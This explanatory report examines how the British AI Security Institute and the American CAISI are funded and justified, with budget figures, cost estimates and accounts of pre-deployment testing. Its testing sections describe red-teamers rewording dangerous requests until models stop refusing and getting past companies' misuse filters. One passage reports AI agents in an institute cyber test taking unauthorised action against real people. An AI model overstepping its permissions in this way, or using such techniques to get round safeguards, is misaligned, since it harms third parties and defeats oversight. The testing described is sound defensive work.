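# How to justify and fund government AI safety institutes: public cost or value to AI developers

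## Government AI testing bodies and their budgets

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to block a release. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Taxpayers fund both, and the companies whose models they test normally pay nothing. How large the budgets should be remains unsettled. In June 2026 the sponsor of the main American bill on the subject asked for five times the amount in the bill, then withdrew the request.

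The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments that signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration in November 2023 saw the gravest risks in these models, from both deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical offices inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly test models, but also do research, contribute to technical standards and act as a go-between for governments and companies. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the AI market.

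### How a test runs

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives testers access to a model before its public release. AISI tested at least three frontier models this way in its first year or so, including Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces this access to a Downing Street meeting in May 2023. At that meeting, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let a government task force, AISI's forerunner, test their latest models before release.

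The promise of "early or priority access" left the terms open. Officials first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused, because handing weights to one government would invite requests from others, and because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from hostile actors. Officials then concluded that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind, and dropped the request.

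AISI's tests would run on the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a developer who could watch the tests might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. Under a compromise, the companies keep no logs of the tests and do not require individual testers to identify themselves.

Once they have access, teams of AI researchers and national-security officials check whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or could escape its makers' control. Some tests measure capability by setting the model tasks and recording how far it gets. Other tests examine the safeguards through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does, for instance by rewording a dangerous request until the model stops refusing it. The AI Security Institute's listed subjects now also include how AI influences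 people's views and whether models can do AI research on their own. The institute tests models before and after launch, and gives away much of its testing software.

The public learned the outcome of the Gemini Ultra test only because two people who knew of it told TIME that it had found no significant, previously unknown risks. AISI often does not disclose its results or whether the company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. AISI shares more with governments, since part of its job is to inform policymakers in Britain and allied countries.

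Developers sometimes publish government testers' findings in the system card or model card they issue with a new model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

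Access is voluntary in both countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the American institute (CAISI) since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies signed up in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. No statute establishes CAISI, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress, and neither federal agencies nor developers have to follow its findings. Other parts of government hold the power to stop a release. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI, which is part of that department, played only a marginal part in the decision. AISI is also part of a ministry, as a directorate of the Department for Science,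 Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and has no direct regulatory powers.

Published accounts of the agreements mention no fee. According to TIME, the British negotiations centred on model weights and logs. Tom's Hardware describes the five American deals as covering access and policy priorities. AISI's list of its resources includes government funding, public computing power and access to models, but no income from companies. The American terms are harder to check because in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that detailed the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing therefore appears to be free as a rule, although this is inferred from the lack of any mention of payment rather than from a clause that rules it out.

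### AISI: four figures for one institute

The sums in circulation for AISI cover different periods, and comparing them directly produces growth or cuts that never happened.

The oldest figure for AISI's funding is the £100m that the UK government announced in April 2023 as initial money for the task force that became the institute. It was never a yearly budget, but press reports still gave it as the institute's funding in January 2025. Araujo and colleagues listed it in their comparison of institutes as funding "until 2030", though later decisions soon made that time frame outdated.

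In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets several years ahead, gave the institute £240m, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The department's plan, published that October, spreads this evenly over the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). That is £60m a year, about 9% less than the £66m the plan gives for 2025/26, and the amount does not rise with inflation. The department says in a footnote that the money is enough "to maintain current operations", and warns that all the figures are a guide and may not match what it finally spends. AISI's website lists its funding as £66m per financial year, which matches the plan for 2025/26 but not for the years after it.

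AISI also reports priority access to more than £1.5bn worth of public computing power, listed separately from its funding. Its £66m budget pays for much besides tests of companies' models, including research on making AI systems safer. Dividing the budget by the number of models tested would therefore not give the price of a test.

The latest funding increase came in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an extra £120m for testing, research and technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor kept the figure in the Budget.

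None of these texts gives the period that the £120m covers, although the Treasury gives one for other items in the package, such as £23m "over the next three years" for an institute that studies the economics of AI and £10m a year for work on jobs. If the government spread AISI's money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would add £40m a year and bring the annual budget to £100m. If AISI received it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180m. The period will remain unclear at least until the department publishes a new plan.

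The package also includes money that is easy to mistake for AISI's. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, puts total funding for AI security at more than £415m. Of that, £100m goes to a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised. techUK had asked the government to give AISI more money.

### CAISI: $10m, $11m or $15m

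An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually for one year. CAISI's comes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. Congress gave NIST $1.85bn for fiscal 2026, which ends in September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts the AI share of that at $55m, including $10m for CAISI. But the statement that accompanied the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55m on AI and allows "up to" $10m of it to go to CAISI, so the center could receive less. CAISI also received $10m in each of the two preceding years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its appropriation did not grow while the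 number of developers with agreements rose from two to five.

The figure of roughly $15m for 2026 includes $5m of borrowed money. Transformer explains that, on top of the $10m from Congress, CAISI has a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. Congress created that fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies replace outdated technology, and agencies repay at least part of what they take. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers required repayment of at least half from February 2024 and have prioritized full repayment since May 2025, with exceptions for urgent projects. If CAISI borrowed on the usual terms, the extra $5m a year is an advance on its later budgets. The center can spend $15m now, but $10m is the better measure of what Congress has decided the work is worth per year.

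NIST itself uses a third baseline for CAISI, $11.0m. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the president's request for fiscal 2027, which would add $17.0m and bring CAISI to $28.0m. Adding the same increase to the $10m appropriation gives $27m, so both totals describe the same request. NIST's slides do not break down the extra $1m in the starting figure. The request would expand CAISI while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9m to $729.2m.

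These baselines also affect the comparison with Britain. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120m to $161m. At that rate, £66m is about $89m, which is nearly six times $15m. The ratio rises to eight if the comparison uses AISI's planned £60m and CAISI's appropriation without the loan.

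### What Congress has done

H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation sets the level that Congress may fund, but the center would still need an appropriation each year to get the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100m a year. He withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say what the center needs to do its job. Transformer reports that a House rule was also an obstacle, because it prevents such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20m for CAISI.

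The $100m is a well-informed legislator's estimate, presented at the markup without a costing, but it does have support. At a hearing in July Obernolte repeated that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources. His reason was recruitment, since the people who can test frontier models earn far more in private companies. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had already said she would have voted for the amendment.

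As of 17 September, none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte said he might combine them with other measures for a vote in December. Congress had also passed no regular appropriations bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. If the same terms apply to the Commerce Department, as is usual with stopgap laws, CAISI began the fiscal year with about $10m plus whatever is left of its loan. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the Commerce Department's funding bill on 12 November.

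### Other countries, and the figures side by side

Comparable figures for other institutes are scarce, and most are start-up sums or totals. Araujo and colleagues collected them in October 2024. Canada had announced C$50m for its institute that April. Singapore had put $37m into its Digital Trust Centre in 2022, before making it the country's safety institute, and its current funding was unclear. The EU AI Office, which has regulatory duties that AISI and CAISI lack, had €46.5m in set-up funding. They found no clear figure for Japan. None of these amounts should be treated as an annual budget comparable to AISI's £60m.

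| Body | Period | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | from April 2023 | £100m | Initial funding for the task force and then the institute; not annual | Araujo and colleagues |
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66m | One year's budget | DSIT |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | Four-year total, £60m a year | DSIT |
| AISI | not stated | £120m | Addition in the October 2026 Budget | HM Treasury |
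| CAISI (US) | fiscal 2026 | up to $10m | Appropriation, within $55m for NIST's AI work | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI | fiscal 2026 | about $15m | Appropriation plus half of a $10m loan | Transformer |
| CAISI | fiscal 2027 | $28.0m | President's request; Congress has not acted on it | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI | fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m a year | Authorisation in H.R. 9363, not yet law | Roll Call |
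| CAISI | per year | $100m | Obernolte's amendment, withdrawn | Roll Call |
| Canada's institute | announced April 2024 | C$50m | Total, no annual figure | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022 | $37m | Start-up funding | Araujo and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | as of October 2024 | €46.5m | Start-up funding | Araujo and colleagues |
| Japan's institute | as of October 2024 | unclear | No clear figure | Araujo and colleagues |

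### Two ways to defend the money

Some of the work these budgets fund is not done for AI developers. CAISI examines Chinese models, and AISI briefs ministers and pays outside researchers to work on problems that no single company has to solve. But pre-deployment testing gives a company a free second assessment of its product by people with national-security knowledge that it may not have in house.

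Governments already justify AI safety institutes on both public safety and economic grounds. AISI says its purpose is to equip governments to keep the public safe. In its request for $28.0m, the US government promises faster innovation and worldwide adoption of American AI, and the British Treasury says security spending gives investors the confidence to build in the UK. These arguments lead to different budgets and different payers. Should the state fund a safety institute as a public task whether or not developers benefit, or should governments justify the spending by the testing's value to the companies they test?

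## Funding an institute as a cost centre

In management accounting, a cost centre is a unit "responsible only for its costs" (Averkamp, *What is the difference between a cost center and a profit center?*). The managers of a profit centre answer for revenues as well as costs, and so for the profit. A body that charges users enough to cover its costs, but not to make a surplus, falls between the two.

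The parent organisation checks a cost centre by comparing its actual spending with its budget, which The Open University's *Cost centre, cost object and centres* lists as one use of the concept. AISI and CAISI both fit the definition, since each receives a budget for a task and neither reports income from the companies it tests. AISI also buys outside work, including a contract for research and evaluations to support officials who make decisions about AI security. A notice on the British procurement site Find a Tender values the contract at £5m.

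The term "cost centre" describes how an organisation budgets for a unit, not how valuable the unit's work is. AccountingCoach's *Definition of Cost Center* lists quality control and maintenance departments as examples. A manufacturer that closed its quality control department would save the department's budget but later lose money through returns and lost customers. The benefit of an AI safety institute is harder to see in the government's accounts, because much of it goes to people outside government, who are spared attacks and accidents. A government can therefore run an institute as a cost centre and justify it entirely by its public value, meaning what the work is worth to society as a whole.

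### The argument for taxpayer funding

The usual case for funding an institute this way has three steps:

1. Governments need knowledge of AI risks that is independent of the companies selling the models.
2. Markets supply too little of that knowledge, because it is a public good.
3. Taxpayers should therefore fund the work, at whatever the task costs.

Recent events support the claim that governments need such knowledge. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, described how the American government reacted to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger hacking abilities than their predecessors. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its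 release. Britain was better prepared, and AISI had access to Mythos and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The former prime minister Rishi Sunak told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

However, an institute may not be able to meet the need for independent knowledge. AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, so they draw their own conclusions from material that others have selected. The knowledge also has to reach people who can act on it. The infrastructure agency lacked access to Mythos because of a failure to share the model across government, which a larger budget for CAISI would not have fixed by itself.

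The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, defines public goods by two properties: suppliers cannot restrict their use, and one person's use does not affect anyone else's. Economists generally expect markets to provide too few of these goods because suppliers cannot charge for them. Published findings about a dangerous model fit this definition well. A bank in Leeds and a hospital in Ohio can both act on them, and neither has a reason to pay for them.

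Other products of an institute fit the definition of a public good less well. AISI could charge for its testing software, which it now gives away. A confidential report to a developer is a private service, and staff cannot spend the same hours on other work. A secret briefing to an intelligence agency is also private, but it helps to protect the whole population, and the Treasury's manual gives national security as a typical public good. The public-good argument is therefore strong for published research and national security work, and weaker for advice that only one company receives.

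*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that private producers invest too little in valid benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that testers use to compare models. A planner acting for society would keep investing until the last pound spent added only £1 of value. A private producer receives only a fraction of that value, α, and so stops earlier. If α is 0.2, the producer stops when another pound would still create £5 of value for society, because the producer would receive only £1 of it.

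The model implies underinvestment because it assumes that α is less than one, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall. Esposito and Zhang list the actual value of α as an open question. Private and academic suppliers also produce a good deal already. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, developed ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark that both governments use. IFP assigns few staff to testing general capabilities because it considers industry already good at this. The case for public funding is stronger where a developer has little reason to look for problems, or where the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

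The least secure step in the argument is from "markets supply too little" to "taxpayers should pay". A public good needs a source of money other than voluntary purchase, but that could be taxation or a levy, a compulsory charge on all developers. In British appraisal, taxes are transfers from one part of society to another, so a levy would change who bears the cost of testing but not the resources it uses. The argument also does not require a government body to do the work, since ministers could pay universities or independent testers. Two practical reasons favour an institute inside government: some tests need classified knowledge of weapons, and some results are too sensitive to leave government.

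### Tests that the developer would not buy

Evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest example of work that has public value but is unlikely to attract a paying customer. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Moonshot had also announced that it would soon publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run it on their own computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the release.

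ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, but the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

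The testers also ran Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks that an attacker has already entered. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they describe the results as preliminary.

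Moonshot had little reason to pay for a public report that its model trailed American rivals and would help with attacks. This is an inference from the company's incentives, since the assessment mentions no payment or agreement. Moonshot might have liked to advertise the model's lead over GLM-5.2, but a company that wanted only favourable results would commission a different test. The full result is useful to network defenders and to officials deciding whether to allow the model on government systems, among others. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot had released the weights, which meant the company no longer controlled who used or tested the model.

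Governments can also use a series of such tests to estimate how long they have before open-weight models match closed ones. AISI (2026) found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI chose these two models because each was a candidate for the leading open-weight model when it was released. CAISI has followed Moonshot since at least November 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. All developers can read this record of results, but no single developer would pay to maintain it.

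### What the task costs

To set a budget equal to the cost of a task, someone has to list the task's parts and price them. IFP did this for CAISI in 2026. It took the center's duties from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a Commerce Department announcement, then estimated the staff and computing each would need. It also spoke to members of leading testing organisations and compared its numbers with AISI's staffing. The Action Plan's recommendations are not legally binding, so IFP priced what the administration would like CAISI to do.

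A "limited" CAISI would cost $26m a year, close to the president's request for fiscal 2027, and would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84m and carry out every duty on the list, including closer work with the intelligence agencies and a larger role in international standards.

Most of the cost is staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 per technical employee. Four workstreams total $52.0m, enough for roughly 149 people at that rate if all the money goes on staff. IFP then adds support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing power. The table applies IFP's stated ratios and flat cost per employee, and shows the running total at each step.

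| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | $3.5m |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | $28.1m |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m | $41.8m |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | $52.0m |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 technical staff | $5.2m to $8.7m | $57.2m to $60.7m |
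| Other overhead, 10% | $5.7m to $6.1m | $62.9m to $66.7m |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of the total including overhead | $6.3m to $6.7m | $69.2m to $73.4m |
| Computing power, 8% of the same base | $5.0m to $5.3m | $74.2m to $78.7m |
| Gap to IFP's total | $5.3m to $9.8m | $84m |

The published figures therefore account for $74m to $79m of the $84m. Reaching the full amount with the other ratios unchanged would take about one support employee for every four technical staff, well outside the stated range. IFP refers readers to a spreadsheet for the individual costs, but its text does not explain the gap or break down the $26m version. IFP's summary also describes $84m as the minimum CAISI would need, while its appendix describes it as the maximum. The extra 10% for overhead may count some costs twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers more than salaries.

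None of this changes the order of magnitude, and even the lowest reconstruction is about five times CAISI's current $15m. An assumption about how long tests last could matter more. IFP expects evaluations to run "for many years" before they need major updates, so the staff who build them can later move to other work. But in Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark loses its value as AI improves, because a test that every leading model passes no longer separates them, and harder replacements need scarcer experts. The simulated network attack supports their view, since four publicly released closed models had completed it before Kimi K3 did. If tests lose their value this quickly, the $24.6m for developing them is a permanent expense that may grow.

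IFP also points out that $84m is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The United States could therefore afford an equipped CAISI, but adding up the cost of its inputs cannot show that the center would be worth the money.

### Valuing work that has no price

The UK government requires departments to compare spending options by their social value, which covers everything that affects the wellbeing of UK residents, including their security. When officials can estimate the benefits in money, they subtract the costs from the benefits. When they cannot, as is usual for national security, they compare the costs of different ways to reach the same objective. For AISI, that could mean comparing the cost of an in-house test with that of a contractor's test of the same quality. A proposal whose costs exceed its monetary benefits may still be good value if its other benefits are large enough.

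British appraisal rules count effects on UK residents, so a test that saved an American developer $50m would not add $50m to AISI's benefits. The saving would count only to the extent that UK residents gained from it, for instance as customers, employees or shareholders. The rules also exclude outcomes that would have happened anyway, so fixing a flaw does not count as a benefit of AISI if the developer would have found and fixed it without the institute.

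IFP notes that other US federal agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, and that the amount they were willing to pay would give some evidence of how much they value the work. IFP does not expect such purchases to fund even the limited version of the center.

For benefits without a price, the Treasury suggests calculating a switching value: how large would the benefit have to be for the proposal to break even? Officials then explain whether a benefit of that size is likely. For AISI's £66m budget in 2025/26, the calculation can take this form:

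p × r × H = £66m

Here H is the cost of a harmful event to people in Britain, p is the chance of the event in a given year without the institute, and r is the share of that chance that the institute's work removes. The Treasury's guidance contains no estimates of harm from AI, so the amounts in the table are hypothetical.

| Cost of the event (H) | Cut in yearly probability needed | Share of risk to remove if p is 10% | Share of risk to remove if p is 1% |
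|---|---|---|---|
| £1bn | 6.6 percentage points | 66% | impossible |
| £10bn | 0.66 points | 6.6% | 66% |
| £100bn | 0.066 points | 0.66% | 6.6% |

Making a rare £1bn accident less likely would not be enough on its own to justify an institute's budget. If an event would cost £100bn and had a 1% chance of happening each year, the institute would have to remove about one fifteenth of the risk to break even. It could also break even by preventing smaller, more frequent harms, such as one £200m cyberattack every three years. Appraisers can include harm to people by using the value they assign to small reductions in the risk of death. If they used £2m per prevented death, a round figure for illustration, AISI would have to prevent 33 expected deaths a year.

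Several adjustments raise the amount of harm AISI has to prevent to justify its funding. Its priority access to public computing power comes on top of the £66m, and those computers could do other work. Benefits that arrive later also count for less. At the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5%, a harm prevented five years from now would have to be worth about £78m to justify spending £66m today. Any damage caused by testing also reduces the benefit. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. However, AISI's research and advice have benefits besides preventing disasters, and these lower the amount of harm it has to prevent.

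The calculation is least helpful for the catastrophes that worry many supporters of the institutes. If the event would cost £1tn, reducing its yearly probability by about 1 in 15,000 would justify the budget. Nobody can measure a change that small, and the same reasoning would justify a budget ten times larger if the institute could reduce the probability by 1 in 1,500. The Treasury asks officials to judge switching values against past evidence, which hardly exists for AI catastrophes. A minister can reasonably conclude that £66m is worth spending for even a slight reduction in such risks, but the calculation cannot show whether £66m is better than £40m or £100m. That choice depends on what an additional team of testers would find that the existing teams would miss.

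### Objections to cost-based budgets

A common complaint about cost-based budgets is that they reward spending over results. A cost centre has no sales to show that anyone wanted its work, and if it spends less than its budget, it may receive less the next year. Governments can respond by setting targets for results as well as spending, and the Treasury already asks for measurable objectives. A target for the number of tests completed would give an institute a reason to choose easy ones. Better measures would be the number of serious flaws that developers confirm and fix, or the time from receiving access to reporting results. AISI already has some of this information because companies tell its testers how they responded to the flaws it found.

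Outsiders cannot check such measures while the institute keeps much of its work private. As a partial solution, Esposito and Zhang would keep the test questions secret, so that developers cannot train models to answer them, but publish who wrote the tests, how the testers work and when they retire a test. Parliament or Congress could then examine the quality of the work without exposing the questions.

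Another objection is that legislators can easily cut a unit with no income and few visible successes. The American institute's history gives this some support. Robusto points out in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* that Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in fiscal 2024, the year it first funded the institute. NIST's leaders also have wide discretion over about 70% of the agency's main research account. IFP sees this as a way to give CAISI more money quickly, but later leaders could use the same discretion to move money away again.

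Multi-year budgets reduce the danger, and Britain has planned AISI's funding to 2029/30. Political support helps too. More than 90 groups, including OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, backed NIST's budget request for fiscal 2025. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argued that CAISI needs more capacity. Fee income would not necessarily be safer while testing is voluntary, because a company that disliked the results could stop submitting models.

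The objection about pay has the strongest evidence. AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times. That is almost the same as the salary IFP assumes for CAISI. Many of AISI's employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Esposito and Zhang studied evaluation work by more than 1,000 professionals on the hiring platform micro1. Compared with pay in their main jobs, people doing the hardest tasks earned an hourly premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest. Those workers were mostly lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial specialists doing individual tasks, so the figure shows that expert testers are scarce but doesn't measure the pay gap between AISI and an AI company.

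AISI has still recruited people from OpenAI and Google, some of whom treat the job as a limited period of public service. Recruiting this way works for a team of about 100 but may not for one several times larger. Staff who leave after two years also take their experience with them.

Current budgets could cover higher pay. If 100 AISI employees each earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5m, or 22% of the £66m budget, before pensions and employer taxes. IFP's plan includes 20 senior researchers at $350,000 each, and doubling that amount would add $7m to CAISI's $84m, before overhead and other items calculated as percentages. Public-sector pay rules are the tighter limit, though IFP notes that NIST can already use special hiring authorities to pay senior scientists above the normal ceiling. A fee-funded institute that employed ordinary civil servants would face the same ceiling, so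 changing who pays for the tests would not by itself raise the testers' salaries.

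## What government testing is worth to AI developers

A government could instead justify an institute's budget by what its tests are worth to the developers whose models it examines. The strongest argument is that institute testers find faults a developer's own staff miss, and know things about weapons, spying and cyber attacks that AI companies mostly don't. Customers also trust a model more once a government has examined it. One serious fault in a widely used product could cost its developer more than an institute spends in a year, so the budget is small compared with the benefit.

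Supporters usually make one part of this argument at a time, so the full version has to be pieced together from several sources. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column, argues that independent testers would calm public fears and that AISI suits the role because it has no commercial conflicts of interest. But the column also calls for AISI to have the power to stop dangerous models, which few developers would see as a service to them. The claims about missed faults and scarce knowledge appear in an August 2026 article from CEPA, an American foreign-policy think tank, whose author holds a Google public policy fellowship. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to inform governments and help developers strengthen their systems. HM Treasury expects security spending to encourage businesses and public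 services to adopt AI. None of these sources compares the benefit to developers with an institute's budget, so the claim that the budget is small by comparison still needs a calculation to support it.

### What the institutes found at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from two accounts that the companies published on 12 September 2025. The clearest case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and later tested the released version. Its team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team first thought the product's other protections made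 the flaws useless to attackers, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, its rule enforcement and the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked across the whole system set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

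CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed all of these weaknesses before it released GPT-5. OpenAI does not make that claim. It describes a cycle of testing and repair that continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with both institutes. The work centred on the company's classifiers, AI filters that detect attempts to get dangerous material out of a model. Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of the filters, models with and without protection, design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. The testers found several ways past the filters, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. In response to another, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have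 stopped one attack and left similar ones open. The institutes also advised Anthropic on the evidence it needed to support its view of the risks.

These are the companies' own accounts of work that reflects well on them. CAISI also reports concrete improvements but refers readers to the two company posts for the details. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* adds an outside view from Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, who has found commercial models harder to misuse with each release. His experience is consistent with the companies' accounts, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the institutes and how much from the companies' own work. The individual findings are still believable, because a developer has little reason to invent a flaw that let attackers into its users' accounts.

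It is less clear whether the developers would have found the same faults without help. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, and AISI still reported many faults. But OpenAI had given AISI advantages that an attacker would not have, by switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts and showing the testers how the safeguards worked. Some of the faults would have been much harder for a malicious user to reach, so OpenAI avoided a smaller loss by fixing them.

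AISI continued to find faults in 2026. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. Transformer counted AISI findings in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but these are harder to value because Transformer doesn't describe how serious they were or what the developers changed. CEPA credits AISI with finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If that is right, developers gain something from testing each new release.

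Governments supply some knowledge that would be hard to buy. Anthropic mentions intelligence analysis and the study of how attackers are likely to behave. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a separate project with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons. Together they built a filter against nuclear misuse that Anthropic now runs on conversations with its Claude models. However, the NNSA is not an AI safety institute, and a developer that can work directly with a specialist agency has less need of an institute for that kind of knowledge.

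The claim about trust has the weakest support. OpenAI believes that outside analysis builds trust in its systems, but neither company reports winning or keeping a customer because of a government test. In the TechRadar commentary *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, Schwartz suggests that a government "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI, which would not want a rival to get one first. AISI and CAISI give no such stamp. If they did, the advantage over competitors would disappear once every leading developer had one, leaving only the benefit of a more trusted industry.

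### Three ways to price the benefit

Economists could estimate the private value of a test from its replacement cost, the loss it avoids or the developer's willingness to pay. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they have a named source.

Replacement cost is what the developer would spend to buy the same test privately. If a test takes 3,000 hours of specialist work at £250 an hour, plus £150,000 of computing, the developer saves £900,000 by getting it free. For comparison, the 5,000 hours of other testing that OpenAI reports would cost £1.25m at the same hourly rate.

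Private substitutes exist for at least some of this work. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, a non-profit tester, alongside AISI and CAISI. The company also runs bug bounties, which pay members of the public for reporting faults. It values the bounties for the number and variety of reports, and uses specialist teams to find subtler faults.

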